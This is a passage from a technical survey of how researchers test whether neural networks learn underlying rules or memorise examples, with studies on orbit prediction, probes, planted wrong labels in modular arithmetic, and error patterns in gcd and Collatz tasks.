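To check the method, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple learner they call an oracle. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law from all five samples. Symbolic regression can therefore find the law when predictions follow it, but the network's predictions did not follow it.

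The five formulas are good evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law, but weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that it behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. Their appendix describes a single fine-tuned network, with 1,000 of its predictions drawn at random for each formula search. One network computes one function, and if that function has no short formula, the search may return a different bad fit each time.

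The oracle was a nearest-neighbour learner that averaged the known forces for the two most similar physical states. It had no more knowledge of Newton's law than the network did, and it succeeded because its inputs already described the physical state. The experiment thus tests whether the network arranges orbits by physical state, so that similar states get similar answers. A network could pass by interpolating between known examples, without learning Newton's law.

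The oracle also had information about each planet's mass that the network mostly lacked. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so its positions barely reveal it. Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning set did include the correct force at two moments of every test orbit. The network could use these to work out the missing factor, but only by storing a separate fact about each orbit.

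Two of their other results show that this can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, and the predictions were still poor. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies then move visibly around a common centre, so both masses can be worked out from their paths. Symbolic regression still gave a false law, m₁/exp(r).

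### Same state, same answer

Force is only one quantity that depends on the physical state. Vafa and colleagues devised a test that uses many made-up tasks, so that the result doesn't rely on one choice of quantity. They call it an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some answers over others when the examples are consistent with several.

Their simplest case is a marker on a line of five positions, which starts at position 1 and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. A network first learns to predict legal moves. For each made-up task, the experimenter gives every position a random answer, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on 100 examples. After 100 such tasks, two measures compare the predictions for pairs of new sequences:

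- Same state, same answer: how often two sequences that end in the same state get the same prediction. Vafa and colleagues abbreviate it to R-IB.
- Different state, different answer: how often two sequences that end in different states get different predictions. Their abbreviation is D-IB.

Both measures are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always answers 0 would score 1 on the same-state measure and 0 on the other, while one that guesses at random for every new sequence would score the reverse. Only a network that uses the state would score 1 on both, so neither measure means much alone.

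Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on Othello, a board game in which the state is the arrangement of the pieces. They tested five network designs with from-scratch controls, which they did not report for the force experiment. The table shows a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time:

| Network | Line: same state | Line: different state | Othello: same state | Othello: different state |
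|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, from scratch | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All the trained networks predicted legal moves on the line perfectly, but their probe scores were far from perfect. For Othello, training on moves left the transformer's same-state score unchanged and lowered its other score, so judged by the probe alone, the transformer had learned nothing useful about the board.

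An ordinary transfer test on the same game gave a different result. On the task of judging whether black or white had more pieces, the transformer trained on moves got 95.6% right and the from-scratch control 75.4%. The transformer also did better on two other questions about the board, by 96.5% to 85.5% and by 99.6% to 96.7%. The probe and the learning curve therefore measure different things. A network can hold enough information about the board to learn real questions quickly, yet fail to treat two move sequences that lead to the same board alike when the answers are arbitrary and the examples few. Across all the networks tested, probe scores were still positively correlated with transfer performance, with coefficients from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the question.

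The number of fine-tuning examples also changes the scores. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 on the same-state measure and 0.36 on the different-state measure, so it was giving nearly every input the same answer. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. A comparison between two networks is therefore fair only if both were fine-tuned on the same number of examples.

Vafa and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the low scores. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line allow the same moves, and many different Othello boards also share the same legal moves. The networks were more likely to give two states the same answer if the states had the same legal moves. For the Othello transformer, the different-state measure was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for the rest. Grouping states by their legal moves is enough to predict the next move but fails on tasks that depend on the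 rest of the board.

### Ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed much of the orbit network's failure to how it received its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The embeddings of these symbols start at random, so the network has to learn from examples how the intervals are arranged in space.

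Liu and colleagues found that the published network had learned only a rough map of positions. The best linear prediction of position from the embeddings had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit decoded this way became a fuzzy cloud of points. Calculating a force requires the distance to the sun, which a network can't get without an accurate map.

They studied the problem in a simpler task, the prediction of sine waves. With V symbols and D training symbols in total, the error of the map followed

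1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

With ten times as many symbols, an equally good map would therefore require about 14 times as much data. Using fewer symbols reduces the data required but makes the positions coarser.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up when the network predicted many steps from its own output, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With a well-chosen amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than those that used symbols, at every amount of training data tested.

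With 100 earlier positions as context, the improved network still did not represent forces well. Its internal values gave the shape and direction of the ellipse almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only with about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. Over a short time step Δt,

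next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The network has the two positions, so it only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. In these simulations the sun had a fixed mass and position, so the acceleration depended only on where the planet was. Because the context was short, the network had little else to learn. The result shows that a transformer can represent the force, but the researchers first had to rule out the alternative.

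The ellipse network also predicted positions more accurately than the force network, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. A researcher who chose between them by their score on the original task would have picked the ellipse network, which had not learned the force.

### What a failed transfer shows

Fitting an ellipse is also a rule. It uses few quantities and gives correct positions for any single planet around a fixed sun, including on new orbits, so a network that does this has not memorised its training orbits. In these cases it behaves like the intended rule, a force calculation, but the two differ when something disturbs the orbit. If another body pushes the planet halfway through the sequence, a force calculation from the last two positions remains correct, while an ellipse fitted to all 100 positions would mix the old orbit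 with the new one. This test would show which procedure a network uses, and it would not require fine-tuning.

Poor force predictions after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence of memorisation. They show that, with those examples and that training method, the network did not turn what it had learned into accurate force predictions. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the force fine-tuning with their two-position network, so it is unknown whether that network would have passed the test that the original network failed.

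Fine-tuning can also destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared the network's internal values before and after fine-tuning. The deeper layers changed greatly. The network discarded quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance from the sun, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the five formulas, three of which don't include distance.

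Internò and colleagues then kept the trained weights fixed and fitted only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal values. This readout recovered the inverse-square law on systems outside the training range. They report correlations with the true values above 0.90 for such readouts, compared with about 0.05 when fine-tuning had destroyed the structure. Liu and colleagues may have found a poor map because they examined the embeddings of the input symbols, which later layers may partly correct.

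Vafa and colleagues had already objected to this kind of evidence because many different quantities may be readable from a network's internal values, and a successful readout doesn't show which of them the network uses when it learns something new. The disagreement is partly about what "having learned the law" means. If it means that the information is present in the network, the frozen readout is the better test. If it means that the network will build on the law in new tasks, fine-tuning tests this more directly, as long as the training method doesn't erase what the network had learned.

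Fine-tuning can mislead in the opposite way, by teaching the rule to a network that had not learned it. Internò and colleagues also fine-tuned networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. After full fine-tuning, such a network estimated the internal energy of the explosion with an average error of about 18%, though the margin on that figure was just as large. A linear formula applied to the raw inputs had an error of 142%. The network's low error came from the fine-tuning data, since the original training had failed. A control network trained from scratch would have revealed this, because it would have learned about as fast.

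The experimenter can check the main explanations for a failed transfer separately:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The inputs do not determine the new answer | Give the oracle only what the network receives |
| The encoding hides distances or sizes | Repeat the first training stage with another encoding |
| The network uses a different rule that also works | Test cases in which the two rules disagree |
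| Fine-tuning overwrote the old skill | Retest the original task after fine-tuning, and fit a readout with the weights frozen |
| The fine-tuning method was poor | Fine-tune on a large set, where any working method should succeed |

If the new task needs a new output layer, it helps to train that layer first with the other weights frozen. Otherwise, the layer's random starting values cause large, meaningless changes to the other weights. An orbit test also needs a baseline that fits a smooth curve to the labelled forces. With 25 labels on one orbit, as in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, such a curve could closely approximate the other forces on that orbit without using the law of gravity.

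### Asking a language model to state the function

Language models allow a transfer test that small networks do not, because the experimenter can ask for the rule in words. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model much weaker than current ones, on 19 simple functions such as x + 14, 3x and x mod 2. Each training example showed a short program that applied a function with a random six-letter name to a number between −99 and 98, and the model had to give the output. No example defined the function. The researchers then asked the model to write each function's definition, find an input that gives a certain output, and combine functions.

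The 96,000 training examples included each combination of function and input about 13 times on average, so a lookup table would have done nearly perfectly on inputs from the trained range. The questions about the functions' definitions are more informative, because a list of stored outputs doesn't contain the definitions.

A model may also write "x + 14" because it is a common kind of answer. As a baseline, Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often the model gave each correct definition when they asked about one of the other functions. A model that ignored the names and always wrote one of the 19 definitions would give the definition being tested 1 time in 19, or about 5%, whether they asked about the matching function or another one. Only a score above the baseline shows that the model had connected the name with its function.

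The model could state most of the simple functions but had trouble with those that combine multiplication and addition, such as −5x + 3. Results also differed between very similar functions. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never did so for x + 5, often writing x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. The researchers don't know why. Testing only one of the two would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other, so a test needs many functions and a separate score for each.

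The model also did better than the baseline at inverting functions. This can be hard for a model that has stored its examples in one direction, but the difficulty depends on the function. Inversion is a real test only when each output comes from a single input and the inverse differs from the function itself, as with x − 1, where only one input gives −76. For x mod 2, half of all whole numbers give 0, and any of them counted as correct. The identity and −x are their own inverses, so applying the function forwards gives the right answer.

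The model did worst at combining functions. It scored only 6 percentage points above the baseline when it had to apply one function to the output of another, and 20 points above it when adding or subtracting two outputs. Even these scores came after Treutlein and colleagues had trained the model on combinations of eight of the functions, because the task was otherwise too hard. They then tested it on combinations of other functions, using only inputs from −15 to 14. A network that can compute f and g separately may therefore be unable to compute f(g(x)) in one step, so failing at this is weak evidence that it hasn't learned f or g.

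A correct definition doesn't show that the model learned the function from scratch. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Google's language model Gemma 3 12B. They froze its weights and trained a single vector, which they added to the model's internal values wherever the function's name appeared. This was enough for the model to describe functions such as 3x + 2. One vector is far too little to hold a new arithmetic procedure. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of the function and that training only attached the new name to it.

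The outcome also depended on which weights were fine-tuned. When small matrices were added to every layer and fine-tuned, the model almost never described the function correctly. Adding them to a single early layer worked much better, probably because it made overfitting less likely. A model's failure to define the function may therefore be due to the fine-tuning method, as with the orbits.

If the claim is that a model has learned the function behind some number pairs, it may not matter whether it discovered the function or recognised it. A claim that it can learn new rules from examples should be tested with functions it is unlikely to have met. Treutlein and colleagues took a step in this direction by using large constants, and the model could still state and invert functions such as x + 883. But it had already learned addition and the number 883, and only had to connect them. A useful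 control is to fine-tune the same model on pairs with shuffled outputs. The model can memorise these pairs, but they have no simple definition, so any definition it confidently writes is a guess.

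## Planting wrong answers in the training data

When every training answer is random, a network can do nothing but memorise. If the experimenter falsifies only some of the answers, the network can still learn the rule from the others, and its response to the falsified examples shows what it did with them. Suppose the training set for addition modulo 97 contains the false statement 12 + 90 = 61. The trained network can respond in three ways:

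| Answer to 12 + 90 | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 61, the planted answer | The network memorised this example |
| 5, the true answer | The network generalised from other examples, because this one never gave the answer 5 |
| Any other number | It did neither |

A network could produce a single planted answer by chance, so the experimenter plants wrong answers in many training examples. The experimenter then scores the network's outputs on those examples against both the planted answers and the true ones. The held-out test pairs keep their correct answers.

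### From full memorisation to none

Power and colleagues had already planted up to 1,000 false answers with little harm to test accuracy. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, turned the idea into a systematic test. In their main example, they trained on half of the modulo 97 table, about 4,700 pairs, and replaced 35% of the answers with random numbers. The network had one hidden layer of 500 units, or neurons, and received each number as an abstract symbol. Only the weight decay changed between runs:

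| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Planted answers | Name of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Memorised | Coexistence |
| 5 | 70–90% | Near 100% | Partly memorised | Partial inversion |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Not memorised | Full inversion |
| 20 | About 1% | About 1% | Not memorised | Forgetting |

Without weight decay, the network memorised the false answers and also generalised almost perfectly. With a weight decay of 15, test accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher than training accuracy. The network gave the true answers to the falsified problems, and these counted as errors because training accuracy is measured against the given labels.

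With a weight decay of 20, the network first generalised, then lost all it had learned as its weights shrank towards zero. Doshi and colleagues also describe a memorisation phase, in which training accuracy is high but test accuracy is low. It occurs when the training set is small or contains very many wrong answers. They produced another phase, confusion, in which the network never does well on either set, by using strong dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

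They sorted runs into phases by overall training and test accuracy, which doesn't work when few answers are false. With 5% falsified, a network that ignores every false answer still has 95% training accuracy, so it would count as memorising under their 90% threshold. Scoring the falsified examples separately avoids this.

The answer with the second-highest score can also help show whether a network has learned the rule. On falsified examples, Doshi and colleagues found two peaks in the output scores, one at the planted answer and one at the true answer. Weight decay changed which peak was higher. A network that returns the planted answer 61 for 12 + 90 may therefore still give its second-highest score to the true answer, 5.

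### Two groups of neurons

Networks that generalise on modular addition have weights that rise and fall in regular waves as the number increases. Doshi and colleagues used the inverse participation ratio to measure how close each neuron comes to a single wave. Any list of 97 weights is a sum of 97 wave components. If component k accounts for a share sₖ of the list's total squared size, then

inverse participation ratio = Σₖ sₖ²

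The ratio is 1 if one component accounts for everything, 0.5 if two share it equally, and 1/97, or about 0.01, if all 97 share it equally. A pure wave of real numbers consists of two mirror-image components, so it scores 0.5 if the experimenter counts them separately and 1 if they are counted together. Each neuron has three lists of weights, one each for the first number, the second number and the answer. Doshi and colleagues averaged the ratio over all three.

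In the coexistence phase, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low. The researchers removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest ratios, accuracy on the planted answers fell but stayed high on the test pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs. When they started with the highest ratios, test accuracy fell and accuracy on the planted answers held up for longer. Together, these results are good evidence that the two groups have different functions. Either result alone could be explained by one ability being more fragile than the other.

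Weight decay and dropout left few neurons with low ratios. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, did not remove the low-ratio neurons but reduced their influence.

### When pruning recovers little

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, came to a different conclusion about the neurons. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% false answers, ranked the neurons by inverse participation ratio and kept however many gave the best validation accuracy. Keeping only those neurons improved test accuracy somewhat, mostly when few answers were false.

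Liu and Lu recovered far more with another method, which filters each neuron's weights. They found the strongest wave in the neuron's output weights, kept only that frequency in all its weights and deleted the rest. Even with 80% false answers, the filtered network reached near-perfect test accuracy, while a network built from the deleted parts mainly reproduced the planted answers. Filtering the whole network also worked much better than pruning it first and filtering what was left, so the pruned neurons must have contained part of the rule. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread across the network and that many neurons contribute both to applying it and to memorising the planted answers.

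The experiments differ in many ways:

| | Doshi and colleagues | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 35% in the pruning experiment | Up to 80% |
| Hidden neurons | Square their input | Mostly ReLU |
| Training loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy, based on the probability of the given label |
| Number of neurons | 500 | 17 to 4,097 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Ratio calculated from | Input and output weights | Output weights only |
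| Purpose of pruning | To remove memorised answers without lowering test accuracy | To raise low test accuracy |

The last row probably explains much of the disagreement. Doshi and colleagues' network had near-perfect test accuracy, so it could lose neurons that contained some of the rule without visible harm. Liu and Lu found fewer neurons with high ratios under heavy corruption, so the parts of the rule in the other neurons mattered more. Both results can be true if the neurons differ in how much they contribute to each function.

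The number of neurons is unlikely to be the main cause, because Doshi and colleagues could also prune many neurons from networks of up to 10,000 without losing generalisation. The loss function may matter more, since they found that networks trained with cross-entropy needed much more regularisation (weight decay, dropout or another restraint) to resist false answers. The type of neuron can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and Lu's filter also improved networks with squaring neurons. The share of false answers clearly matters, as Liu and Lu's pruning helped more when that share was low. How much the loss function and the type of neuron contribute is less clear.

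Both methods rely on knowing that waves solve the task. In multiplication modulo 113, the weights show no such waves when the numbers are in their usual order, and pruning by the ratio brought no noticeable improvement. Ranking neurons by the largest effect they could have on the output did help. The filter also imposes a wave on every neuron, so applying it to a network trained entirely on random answers would be a useful control. If test accuracy stays near 1%, the filter has not supplied the rule.

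### Memorising on top of the rule

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a similar overlap in ordinary addition. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and falsified 5% of the answers. Every digit of a false answer differed from the matching digit of the true answer, so correct addition could not produce any of its digits.

The network learned the rule before it memorised the planted answers. By step 4,000, it gave the true first digit for nearly all the falsified sums, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. A test at that point would have found no memorisation. After step 5,000, the network began to switch to the planted answers, and by the end of training it returned nearly all of them while remaining almost perfect on new sums.

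After training, the true answer was still present inside the network. When Du and colleagues applied the output layer to the values from an earlier layer, they got the true first digit for about 50% of the falsified sums and the planted digit for about 10%. At the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. For 3536 + 4028, which had the planted answer 6108 instead of 7564, one important neuron's activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after memorisation, though its general pattern across other sums changed little. Replacing the activity in the upper layers with values from before memorisation removed most of the planted answers without reducing accuracy on new sums. This network memorised largely through small adjustments to neurons that also helped with addition.

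### The Rules-and-Facts model

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) asked when one learner can both learn a rule and memorise exceptions well. Each input in their model is a long list of random numbers. Most inputs are labelled by a rule, which gives +1 if a fixed weighted sum of the numbers is positive and −1 otherwise. The remaining share, ε, are "facts", whose labels come from a coin toss. The learner isn't told which inputs are facts. Its memorisation error is the share of facts it gets wrong, and its generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which it breaks the rule. Half of the coin tosses agree with the rule, so a learner that has learned only the rule has a memorisation error of 50%.

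A linear classifier, which can represent only rules of this kind, can't achieve low errors on both. Kernel regression can, because its similarity score has two useful parts. One is proportional to the overlap between two inputs and transfers the rule from one to another. The other is nonlinear and, for long random inputs, matters almost only when the learner compares an input with itself. It lets the learner correct one training answer with little effect on the rest. If μ₁ and μ⋆ are the strengths of the linear and nonlinear parts, the best balance for kernel ridge regression is

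μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This ratio is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are facts and 0.44 when half are, so the nonlinear part needs to be stronger when there are more facts. At this ratio, the learner recalls every fact and also reaches the lowest generalisation error that kernel ridge regression can achieve with any ratio or regularisation. With a stronger linear part, it can reach the same error only with regularisation that makes it forget some facts. With a weaker linear part, it recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well.

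The lowest error is above the theoretical minimum for any method. In one example with 10% facts, it was 20.8%, compared with a minimum of 20.1%, and the relative gap grows with more data. For support vector machines, which use a different loss, perfect recall and the best generalisation did not quite coincide.

Farné and colleagues also trained a four-layer image network to distinguish cats from dogs, with 1,228 randomly labelled car images as the facts to memorise. The output layer with the lowest test error still gave every car its assigned label. This is easier than memorising false sums, because a car is visibly neither a cat nor a dog, whereas nothing about 12 + 90 marks it as an exception.

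### Special answers for chosen pairs

Planted answers can also follow a pattern. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models to add four numbers between 1 and 999. They chose ten pairs, such as 91 and 497, and whenever a pair appeared as the last two numbers, they replaced the sum in the training answer with a meaningless code. These problems made up 1% of the training data. They then tested the models on the same pairs with new first and second numbers, counting the code as memorisation and the correct sum as generalisation.

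Each pair can occur with nearly a million combinations of the other two numbers, so the model had to learn an exception that applies to new problems. Giving the code is not lookup memorisation as this report uses the term. The training data also support the code as the answer, since these pairs never appeared in those positions with a correct sum. The test therefore shows which of two learned patterns the model follows. The researchers stopped training when the model gave the code in 62% of cases and the sum in 38%, so that split is not a finding.

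The model was often close to switching between the correct sum and the code. Huang and colleagues collected thousands of problems in which swapping the first two numbers switched the response, even though the sum and the special pair stayed the same. They used these problems to find neurons whose activity differed between the two responses. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, shifting the activity of those neurons changed the code to the correct sum in 70% of cases and the sum to the code in 68%.

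A control experiment shifted randomly chosen neurons in another model, Meta's Llama 3.2, by random amounts. The model then never gave either response. The random shifts had evidently disrupted the model completely, so they can't show how often a milder random change would switch the response. A better control would use shifts small enough that the model could still do ordinary sums.

### What the corrupted run can tell us

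The outcome can depend entirely on regularisation. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained the same network on 80% of the modulo 113 table with 10% false answers, and changed only the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Planted answers returned | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.0005 | Ignored | High |
| 0.001 | Training failed | Training failed |

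An experimenter could thus conclude that this network memorises, generalises or does both, depending only on the weight decay. The values don't carry over between papers, because Wang and colleagues needed about 1,000 times as much weight decay for a similar effect with AdamW, the training method that Doshi and colleagues used.

False answers also change what the network learns. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the accuracy of ReLU networks on held-out modular arithmetic fell from above 99.9% when no training answers were false to below 1% when 30% were. The wave pattern in their weights faded only gradually. Someone who tested only the network trained on 30% false answers would call it a memoriser, although the same design generalises almost perfectly from clean data.

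Part of such a drop may come from having fewer correct examples. In Doshi and colleagues' main experiment, only 32.5% of the table appeared in the training set with the correct answer. A control network should therefore train on the same set without the falsified examples. If the control generalises and the corrupted network doesn't, the false answers caused the failure to generalise.

The order of learning varies too. Du and colleagues' network learned the true answers first, but in Liu and Lu's networks, accuracy rose on the planted answers before it rose on the correctly labelled pairs. Wang and colleagues explain why this can happen in modular addition. Two correct examples that share a number never share an answer, so what the network learns from one doesn't directly help with the other. A falsified example can share both a number and an answer with another example, because its answer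 is random. In a full modulo 113 table with 10% false answers, a falsified example shares both with about two others on average, and a correct one with only about 0.2.

Liu and Lu report the same early order for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but there chance can explain it. With 5% false labels, accuracy after the first pass through the data was 10.87% on the planted labels and 2.86% on the correctly labelled images. If a network gives the true answer with probability t and otherwise picks at random among the other C − 1 answers, it returns a planted false answer with probability

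(1 − t)/(C − 1)

With t = 2.86% and ten digits, this baseline is 10.8%, so the score is not evidence of memorisation. For addition modulo 97, the baseline is at most about 1%.

Mirrored pairs can distort the result in two ways. If 12 + 90 has a false answer but 90 + 12 has the correct one, a lookup table that ignores order could return the true answer without adding. In Doshi and colleagues' main experiment, this would apply to about a third of the falsified pairs, too few to explain full inversion. Liu and Lu found that a network with the same input weights for both numbers couldn't store different answers for a pair and its mirror. When they gave both the same false answer, the network could memorise it, so its earlier failure came from its design rather than a bias towards the rule.

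Training with planted wrong answers produces a different network, so it gives only indirect evidence about what a network learned from clean data. That evidence is most relevant when the share of wrong answers is small and everything else is unchanged. The experimenter can train with 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% wrong answers, using several seeds for each, and compare held-out accuracy with that of the clean run. If accuracy stays the same while the network returns the planted answers, a network of this design can store exceptions without losing the rule. This doesn't show that the clean network stored any of its correct answers, because the rule and a stored answer give the same output for those examples.

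## Reading the errors and checking the symmetries

A network's mistakes after ordinary training can also show what it has learned. A substitute rule produces patterned errors, whereas lookup memorisation produces arbitrary ones. Both kinds of error lower an accuracy score equally, so the experimenter has to look at the answers themselves.

### Grouping the answers

The experimenter groups the test problems by a mathematical property, such as the correct answer or the remainder when an input is divided by 8. A table then lists the network's most frequent answer in each group and how often it gave that answer. If the network gives the same wrong answer to 99% of a group, it is probably following a rule. Widely scattered answers suggest guessing.

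Some kinds of problem may be so rare that a test set drawn at random from the natural data contains only a handful of them. A stratified test set contains equal numbers of each kind. The experimenter needs both, because the random set estimates accuracy on typical problems and the stratified set shows how many kinds of problem the network can handle.

Anyone who tries enough properties will find some pattern by chance. The experimenter should therefore write down the suspected rule and check whether it predicts the network's answers to new problems, including the wrong answers.

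### The greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (gcd) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the gcd of 8 and 12 is 4. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to compute the gcd of pairs of numbers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base. There are a trillion possible pairs, so hardly any test pair would have occurred in training.

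Two random whole numbers have gcd k with probability 6/(π²k²). This is 61% for k = 1, 15% for k = 2 and 0.6% for k = 10. A network that always outputs 1 would therefore score 61% on random pairs.

To build a stratified test set, Charton picked k at random from 1 to 100, picked two numbers up to 1,000,000/k with no common factor, and multiplied both by k. This gave about 1,000 pairs for each gcd from 1 to 100. Always answering 1 would score 1% on this set. The table shows the best of six runs for some of the bases:

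| Base | Accuracy on random pairs | Gcds from 1 to 100 answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 997 | 61.3% | 1 |
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

The base-420 network seems almost perfect on random pairs, but it gets 62 of the first 100 gcds wrong. Charton found that three rules describe the networks' answers:

1. The network gives the same answer to almost all pairs with the same gcd.
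2. The gcds it gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10, they are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.
3. For any other gcd, it answers with the largest number on this list that divides the gcd.

For example, 45 and 60 have gcd 15. The only numbers on the base-10 list that divide 15 are 1 and 5, so the rules predict the answer 5. In the stratified test, the network answered 5 for essentially every pair with gcd 15. It likewise answered 10 for gcd 30 and 1 for gcd 7.

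The network appears to use only the last digits. In base 10, these show whether a number is divisible by 2, 4, 5 or 25, but divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. Since 420 = 4 × 3 × 5 × 7, the last digits in base 420 also show divisibility by 3 and 7, so the smallest gcd the network gets wrong in that base is 11, which occurs in only 0.5% of random pairs.

This is a substitute rule, and a model using it would pass a random test set. Adding up 6/(π²k²) for the 13 gcds on the base-10 list predicts an overall score of 84.3%, close to the measured 84.7%.

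Natural accuracy can also understate progress. The base-30 network soon got 17 gcds right, which was enough for 93% accuracy on random pairs. It learned another ten over hundreds more epochs of 300,000 examples each, but its accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. A base-1,000 network made no visible progress for about 100 epochs, then learned gcd 3 within five epochs.

### What changes when the training mix changes

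Uniform sampling produces few small numbers, since 90% of the numbers up to a million are above 100,000. When Charton made one-digit numbers as common in training as six-digit ones, the base-10 network got 48 gcds right instead of 13. When he also made large gcds more common, some networks that used larger bases got 91 right.

Making all gcds from 1 to 100 equally common made accuracy on random pairs unstable. A base-10 network scored 81%, 6% and 4% in three successive epochs, yet it got 14 or 15 gcds right each time. The table of most frequent answers explains the changes in score. The network still treated pairs with gcd 1, 3, 7, 9 or 11 as one group, but its usual answer for the group changed from 1 to 19 and then to 73. With the natural mix of gcds, the network settles on 1 because it is by far the most common correct answer in the group, but with the equal mix no answer in the group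 is more common than another.

An experimenter who saw only the natural score would have concluded that the network had suddenly lost the ability to compute gcds. The example also shows why a balanced test set would not necessarily make a good training set.

### Loops of the wrong length

The Collatz sequence starts from any whole number and repeats one step. If the number n is even, the next number is n/2, and if it is odd, the next number is (3n + 1)/2. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, combined several of these steps into one "long step". Starting from an odd number, it climbs until it reaches an even number, then halves until it reaches an odd number again. For example, 13 climbs once to 20, then halves twice, to 10 and 5, so the correct answer for 13 is 5. With c climbs and h halvings, the answer is

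((3/2)^c × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^h

Researchers trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on odd numbers up to a trillion. The best networks got 99.7% right, while the base-3 network got 25%. Accuracy rose in sudden steps and plateaued at the same levels in different bases.

To find out why, Charton and Narayanan grouped the inputs by their last binary digits. These digits determine both loop lengths, and the share of odd numbers with c climbs and h halvings is 1/2^(c+h). Each jump in accuracy came from new groups that the network learned almost perfectly:

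| New loop lengths (climbs, halvings) | Binary endings | Total share of inputs | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 001 | 25% | 25% |
| (2, 1) | 1011 | 37.5% | 37% |
| (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 1101 and 00111 | 56.3% | 55% |
| (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 00101, 10011 and 101111 | 71.9% | 71% |

The base-11 network, for instance, got at least 96% right in the groups in the first two rows and less than 1% elsewhere. Its overall accuracy of 37% therefore doesn't show how reliable it was on any one kind of input.

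Comparing the errors of two networks can also reveal a systematic cause. The networks with bases 15 and 17 each got about 18% of the same 100,000 inputs wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed on about 3% of the inputs, but both failed on 17%.

The wrong answers showed how the calculation had failed. Every correct answer is odd, but a quarter of the base-27 network's answers were even, and these made up 88% of its errors. A network that guessed would give even answers only about half the time. Charton and Narayanan found that about three quarters of the wrong answers were exactly 2, 4, 8 or another power of 2 times the correct one. After one climb, the network could halve at most three times, so it would take 21 to 32, 16, 8 and 4, and stop instead of continuing to 1.

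When the climbing loop was too long, the networks usually gave the result of running the longest loop they had learned and then halving once. Charton and Narayanan conclude that in over 90% of failures the networks perform the correct calculation with the wrong loop length.

"Correct calculation" somewhat overstates what the network did in even bases. In base 26, only 3% of the errors were exactly a power of 2 times the correct answer, while another 56% came within 0.1% of such a value. Every correct answer in an even base ends in an odd digit. The network had learned this pattern, so it gave odd answers even when the faulty calculation should have produced an even number. Still, the errors are good evidence against lookup memorisation, because stored answers to other inputs would not produce so many near-multiples of the correct answer.

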